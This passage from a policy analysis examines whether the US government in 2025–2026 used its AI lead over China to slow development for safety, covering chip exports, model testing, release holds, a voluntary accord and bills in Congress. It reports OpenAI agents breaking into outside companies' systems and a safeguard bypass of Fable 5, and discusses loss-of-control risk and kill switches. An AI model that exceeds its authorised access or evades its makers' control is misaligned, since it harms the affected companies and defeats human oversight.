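Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they specify the minimum guardrails there, readers will be able to tell whether any would limit how fast American labs can develop AI.

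## What the US government has done with the lead

Officials' actions are better evidence than their speeches, because officials who talk about staying ahead might still slow a lab down if something frightened them. The government uses some of the national lead for safety if it makes American companies develop frontier AI more slowly for that purpose and accepts that China may get closer. It extends the lead if it speeds up American companies or holds back Chinese ones. It gives the lead away if it helps Chinese companies catch up and gains no safety in return.

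By this test, many safety measures leave the lead almost unchanged. Reporting rules delay a lab by a few days at most, and a lab that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it to build the next one. To use up any of the lead, the government would have to limit training or companies' internal use of new models.

### Undoing Biden's rules

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Biden's order had required companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not make anyone wait for permission, so the repeal saved the labs little time. The main effect of the repeal was that officials were no longer guaranteed information about what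 the labs were building.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center still tests models and has renegotiated the institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

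The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* mentions a December 2025 order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override these laws without creating a new regulator, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists the proposal as not yet enacted. Alexander estimated that the rules under debate in 2025 would shorten the US lead by three to six days, so blocking them would preserve about that much. Blocking them may matter more in the long run, because a law is one of the few ways to make every lab slow down together.

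### Selling chips to China

Export controls are meant to create the lead, but the administration has repeatedly changed its mind about which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy.

| Date | Decision | Main terms | Effect on the national lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Sales stop | Extended it |
| July–August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Nvidia pays the government 15% of the revenue | Gave some away |
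| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 | Approved customers only; the government takes 25% | Gave more away |
| January 2026 | Commerce Department writes rules for the H200 | Case-by-case licences; China may get at most half as many as American customers | Limited the loss |
| November 2026 | US tightens restrictions before the Shenzhen summit | Newly restricted sales of advanced chips | Extended it |

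Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just within earlier export limits. Lutnick defended selling it, saying it was far from Nvidia's best chip and would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials also linked the decision to trade talks in which the US wanted Chinese rare earths. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so Nvidia sold few.

The H200 was a more serious concession because it was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation and several times as powerful as the H20. Trump still barred sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. The Institute for Progress had projected that direct sales of advanced chips would cut America's advantage over China in new computing power for 2026 from about tenfold to about twofold. The January limits, and Beijing's wish to promote Chinese chips, would make the actual loss smaller.

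Supporters of the sales think they protect the lead in the long run, because each chip Nvidia sells in China replaces one that Huawei would have sold. They may be right, but a lead would be most useful for safety in the next few years, when labs expect AI to take over much of its own development. Giving up computing power now to weaken Huawei later would shrink the lead during those years. The government also took money and trade concessions in return for allowing the sales, and did not ask for restraint in AI development.

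### Who tests new models

CAISI is the companies' main government contact for testing. By 5 May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give it versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can tell a company about a problem but cannot stop a release.

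After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials began drafting a firmer policy. A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful model before release. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump put off signing the draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

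The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
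3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. It is also aimed at hacking, so a model that deceived its makers but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered.

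The White House presented the detailed framework to the leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, and therefore most of China's best models. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to release the framework, which was still unpublished that month according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

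Under one reported term, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment during the review and the company's own employees would have limited access to it, which could slow research. If this kept researchers from using a new model for the full 30 days, the wait would be twice the 15 days Anthropic adopted in November and half the 60-day minimum Amodei wants in law. If the model would have made research 50 percent faster, the lab would lose 15 days' work at the old pace.

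However, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so a lab could use a model internally for weeks before handing it over. The framework is also voluntary, and 30 days is the maximum. If officials applied the limit on employees earlier and enforced it strictly, it would come closer to using some of the lead to slow down for safety than anything else the government has done.

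American officials may soon be the only government testers with early access to the best American models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Two releases held up by the government

The government has interfered with the release of two models, both in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block both models for every foreign national, including those in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

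The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says the White House was worried about China getting access.

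Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

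The Commerce Department has not published the order or said which law it relied on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The department regularly uses that law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for a particular sale, but had never used it so broadly. The law governs who may receive a technology, so it would not obviously let officials stop an American company from training a model.

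Critics struggled to see a consistent policy. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China. Some people saw the order as punishment (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to forbid the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

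Ball also speculated that people who feared AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. The order may have slowed Anthropic a little, since the company's foreign researchers lost access to its best models. But officials were trying to keep a capability from foreigners, which is a way of protecting a lead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought the order could even shrink the lead by driving Chinese-born researchers home.

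In the second case, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

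OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such reviews the norm, saying they kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a general release in early July, which OpenAI planned for 9 July. The public launch was therefore delayed by about two weeks.

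These cases weaken a common objection to the argument about leads, that nobody can make the American labs hold back. The government got both companies to comply without a new law, one of them within hours. Officials have not shown that they would use this power to slow development.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

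Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
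3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** that assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the accord itself creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no penalties, that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators, and that they don't have to publish the findings.

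The accord is broader than the June order because it covers alignment and applies during training, when a lab might first lose control of a model. An auditor who found a serious flaw could take it to the board, but the accord does not require the company to stop while it fixes the flaw.

The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model of three competing labs. The labs could reduce the danger by working harder on safety, but in the model this helps much less than a common speed limit. When Gan had every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, five times the model's usual share, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75 to about 54 percent. When the labs also coordinated their speed, the chance fell to about 4 percent. The accord does not require labs to use any particular share of their computing power for safety.

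Amodei signed the agreement 17 days after he wrote that the industry must slow down, although the agreement did not ask for a slowdown. At the White House he said "we can win safely", according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). He may have accepted the agreement's audits as a first step, since his own plan also begins with outside evaluators.

### The hotline with China

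The safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September is meant to carry warnings of serious incidents, which could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, though no one at OpenAI intended it. If American agents did the same to a Chinese bank or power company, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack unless someone in Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident.

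The hotline does not let either government monitor how fast the other is advancing, as both would need to do before a joint pause in Gan's model. It may still lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests that August, though both went on adding missiles for years. Trump did not seem eager to go further, and by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

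### Whether the government has spent any of the lead

Sorting these measures by the stage of development they affect shows how little they slow it:

| Measure | Limits training? | Limits use inside the lab? | Limits release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | No | No |
| August testing framework | No | Possibly, for up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, if the company takes part |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | Yes, for foreign employees | Yes, for nearly three weeks |
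| Request about GPT-5.6 | No | No | Yes, for about two weeks |
| White House accord | No | Monitoring only | No |
| Hotline with China | No | No | No |

The administration argues that this is the safer course. The June order credits America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and promises that the best and most secure technology will be "deployed rapidly" against threats. On this view, the greatest danger is that a hostile country or criminal will have better AI than the defenders. Voluntary agreements also take effect sooner than laws and are easier to update as the technology changes.

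This argument is fairly strong on hacking, because defenders had Mythos for about six months before a Chinese model nearly matched it. The June cases also show that officials can act quickly when they think a safeguard has failed.

The case is weaker for a model that its own makers cannot control. Moving fast leaves less time to find out what is wrong with the model, and giving defenders early access does not help if the model is the attacker. The administration's answer to this danger is mostly the accord, which relies on companies to report their own problems and to stop voluntarily.

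Critics attack the policy from two sides. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the "voluntary" framework is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic. It calls for Congress to let the government restrict models temporarily, with publicly stated reasons and court review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, also considers the framework a licensing system and fears it will be more arbitrary than Biden's rules.

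Those who want slower development complain that none of this has used up any of the lead, and the record supports them. The delays in June lasted less than three weeks, affected sales far more than research, and did not stop either company from training its next model. The largest deliberate reduction in the national lead came from selling chips to China, and those sales did not provide any time for safety work.

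OpenAI thought the danger serious enough to pause training twice in 2026, and its July incident was public, but the government did not respond by asking other labs to pause. A defender of the administration could answer that it has not yet faced a danger that called for a slowdown, so its record does not prove that it would refuse in an emergency, though OpenAI's pauses weaken this defense.

The US government has ordered one company to withdraw models and asked another to limit a launch, but it is not publicly known to have ordered or asked any lab to slow its development. The companies themselves decided on the training delays of 2026. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its latest model by six weeks, it also urged the federal government to adopt training pauses (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Bills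 in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

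## National-security arguments for AI caution in Washington

The government held back two AI models in June 2026 because officials feared that foreigners or hackers would misuse them. Many politicians who want the United States to dominate AI accept caution on such grounds, since they can support restrictions on a weapon that an enemy might get and still want America to build it first. Four dangers win support for caution in Washington: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that helps them carry out cyberattacks, AI that escapes its makers' control, and unreliable AI in the armed forces. Each has led to policies or bills, but very few of their provisions would slow a lab down.

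### Biological weapons

People who want to build a virus from its genetic code usually have to order the DNA from a company that makes it. The Trump administration's July 2025 Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, proposed requiring any institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It called for enforcing the rule instead of taking institutions' word for it, and for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers.

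This is one of the plan's few calls for a binding safety rule, but the rule would apply to laboratories and DNA suppliers. AI companies would only take part in government tests of their models, so they could follow every biosecurity measure in the plan and still train at full speed.

The passage on testing also describes how the lead helps safety. Officials reasoned that because America leads, the dangers in American models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". A seven-month lead would give officials about seven months to prepare for a new kind of attack. This benefit is a reason to keep the lead, since giving up any of it would leave less time to prepare.

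The previous December, the Republican senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, including Democrats, had introduced a bill that went further, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to check, before release, whether the most powerful models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The review would have come after training, so it would have delayed sales more than research. The sponsors left out bias, lost jobs and other harms that divide the parties. Romney retired weeks later and the bill lapsed.

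### Cyberattacks and broken codes

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, seems to have persuaded officials whom earlier warnings had not. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" after Anthropic announced the model. Until then, Trump officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI, and had dealt with the subject mostly by trying to override state safety laws. Hacking is easier to demonstrate than most dangers, because the result is clear and officials can watch a model break into software they use.

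In July, members of both parties introduced a bill to help companies and the government share information about AI threats, modelled on a decade-old cybersecurity law. Its supporters include groups as different as the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They could agree on the bill partly because sharing warnings doesn't require companies to slow AI development.

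The labs handled a more alarming discovery in December with little public dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

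On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch, according to The Record. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed the discovery was valid. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Security reasoning made this caution easy. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly warn those affected before publishing, so the companies didn't need a new rule. Neither company sells code-breaking, so they lost little by withholding the methods. Because both kept quiet, neither gave the other an advantage, and none of these steps slows their research.

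The lead is useful here, as it was with Mythos. If Chinese labs trail by seven months, they might find the same weaknesses in about July 2027, just after Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching. The margin could be longer, because the seven-month estimate is based on released models and the US labs made these discoveries with unreleased ones. But banks, hospitals and government offices may well take longer to switch than the two companies.

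### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to present as a security threat because the danger comes from the AI itself and need not involve a foreign enemy. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, dealt with this by grouping it with more familiar threats. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, test advanced models both for loss of control and for use as weapons by adversaries. Developers who did not take part would be barred from releasing their models and fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

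Hawley supports competition with China, and earlier in 2025 he had proposed cutting American AI work off from Chinese companies and researchers. A year after he and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act, they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

In OpenAI's July incident, its agents broke into other companies' systems, which made loss of control look much more like an ordinary cyberattack. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).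 Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A kill switch puts little burden on a lab until somebody uses it, so politicians can support one without slowing AI development.

Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to the lab employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The employees had asked for tools to slow that work if necessary. Monitoring would not provide those tools, but it would help officials decide when to use them.

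### Reliable military systems

The Action Plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, to make AI predictable enough for military use. It also proposed a hackathon where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, and a common standard for the AI that intelligence agencies use.

Congress included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI in the defence authorisation act for 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A bill from Sen. Schiff would add safety requirements for AI in lethal strikes, including a clear chain of command, according to his office's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026).

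Some of this research could make frontier models safer in general, since researchers who can tell why a model chose a target may also be able to tell when it is deceiving them. But the Action Plan calls on the US to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military preeminence. The Pentagon can also wait for a reliable product while the lab that sells it keeps training the next model.

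### The three proposals before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
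|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Could it block a model? | Yes | Yes, and each advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, and models must meet government safety standards |
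| Could it limit how fast capabilities grow? | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies use them, even internally. It would let CAISI limit the "rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, presumably including computing power. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

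This is the only one of the three that would give officials a direct way to use the national lead to slow down. If they held American labs to half speed for a year while China kept its pace, the lead would shrink by six months, almost all of its seven-month average. The bill would permit such a limit but not require it.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with fines and incident reports, but the bill's sponsors do not emphasise slowing down. Maloy, its only Republican backer, said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and praised the bill for leaving room for Utah's own rules. She is arguing for testing, and may support a limit on the pace of AI development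 less firmly.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan compromise. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden some state laws. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless they narrowed the override. The version they introduced in July would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models even inside a company, and would have stopped states from passing new laws on audits and incident reporting, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

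### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues judged in their newsletter, Transformer, that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A Transformer poll found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

Democrats still cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He said in September that AI companies should police themselves, and Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

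Earlier attempts stalled even when they had Republican sponsors. In September, Republican senator John Kennedy was preparing a kill switch bill, Hawley had a safety bill and the independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators said none of the three would advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A compromise would probably reopen the question of state laws. A Senate draft that month paired the power to block unsafe models with an override of state rules (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Republicans who want one national rulebook might accept the blocking power in return for the override, but Democrats have just removed the override from their own proposals.

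The SAFE AI Act might come too late even if it passed. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would start 18 months after signing, so if Trump signed it in April 2027, they would take effect in October 2028. If the average gap between American and Chinese models stayed the same, Chinese models would reach today's American frontier long before then. Anthropic already expects AI to double the pace of its own progress.

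### When security calls for speed

Most measures these arguments have produced control who can use a capability, and few control when a lab develops it. In October, Anthropic pitched members of Congress a confidential draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Officials could not block a model just because AI was improving faster than anyone could study it. Six weeks later, Amodei's outline for a federal law went much further, with mandatory waits before labs used new models for research.

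Security arguments can also favour going faster. If officials think China will have a code-breaking model next year, they have good reason to want an American one this year, so that defenders can find the weak codes first. Mythos and the cryptography discoveries support this view, since in both cases an American lead gave defenders time. But this also required a lab to hold back afterwards, and defenders might have had more time if neither country had been advancing so quickly.

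Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to slow down together, because each is less able to see what the others are doing. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Companies may have to keep the results of classified tests secret. Outside evaluators with security clearances could solve part of this problem by confirming that a lab had slowed down without revealing how its models work.

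Politicians also agree more readily on holding China back than on slowing American companies. In the first week of December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that its chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Better enforcement of export controls would help preserve the US lead, but it would not commit anyone to using that lead to slow down for safety.

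### The case for a deal based on security

Some people who want more caution think national-security arguments are the best way to get it. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued that Trump's approach could make a deal with China on AI safety easier. They expect China to build very powerful AI eventually, whatever the US does. They think export controls have slowed China but cannot permanently stop it from getting more computing power, so the US has to plan for a world where both countries have dangerous systems.

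They then argue that Trump makes deals based on shared interests and does not need shared values. Arguments over human rights and the international order have often got in the way of agreements with China, and a president who cares less about those subjects might find it easier to agree on one narrow danger. They also cite Dean Ball's view that Republicans might focus more closely on catastrophic risks than Democrats, who had combined AI safety with many social issues. They point to Trump's January 2025 remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the risk of losing control of AI.

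Part of this has proved correct. Trump and Xi set up a safety channel in September 2026 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" in November, although neither is known to limit the speed of development. Trump's remark about the rabbit was a poorer guide to his later views, since by September he was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

Brundage and Werner want the US to keep competing vigorously, rather than slow down alone, while Washington and Beijing agree on safeguards and check each other's compliance, probably by tracking computing power. They also suggest reassuring Beijing that the US will not use AI to threaten its rule, because a frightened government might cut corners on safety. If they are right, a larger lead is less useful than the argument for export controls suggests, and using it to seek dominance could make China more reckless.

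The national-security arguments are strongest in explaining how a slowdown could gain enough political support. Republicans have already backed proposals to let officials test and stop dangerous models, and a joint slowdown would need similar powers. A president who had treated AI as a security threat might also find it easier to defend an agreement with China, as Nixon did when he signed the missile defence treaty with the Soviet Union. But the president would first have to believe that a model could be dangerous even in American hands, and Trump did not say so after OpenAI's July incident.

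There is also a security argument for slowing American labs before any deal. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too by leaving it less to copy or steal, a point similar to tilmanr and Schaeffer's. Officials who complain that China copies American work could accept this reasoning without believing that AI might escape human control. No senior Trump official is known to have made the argument publicly.
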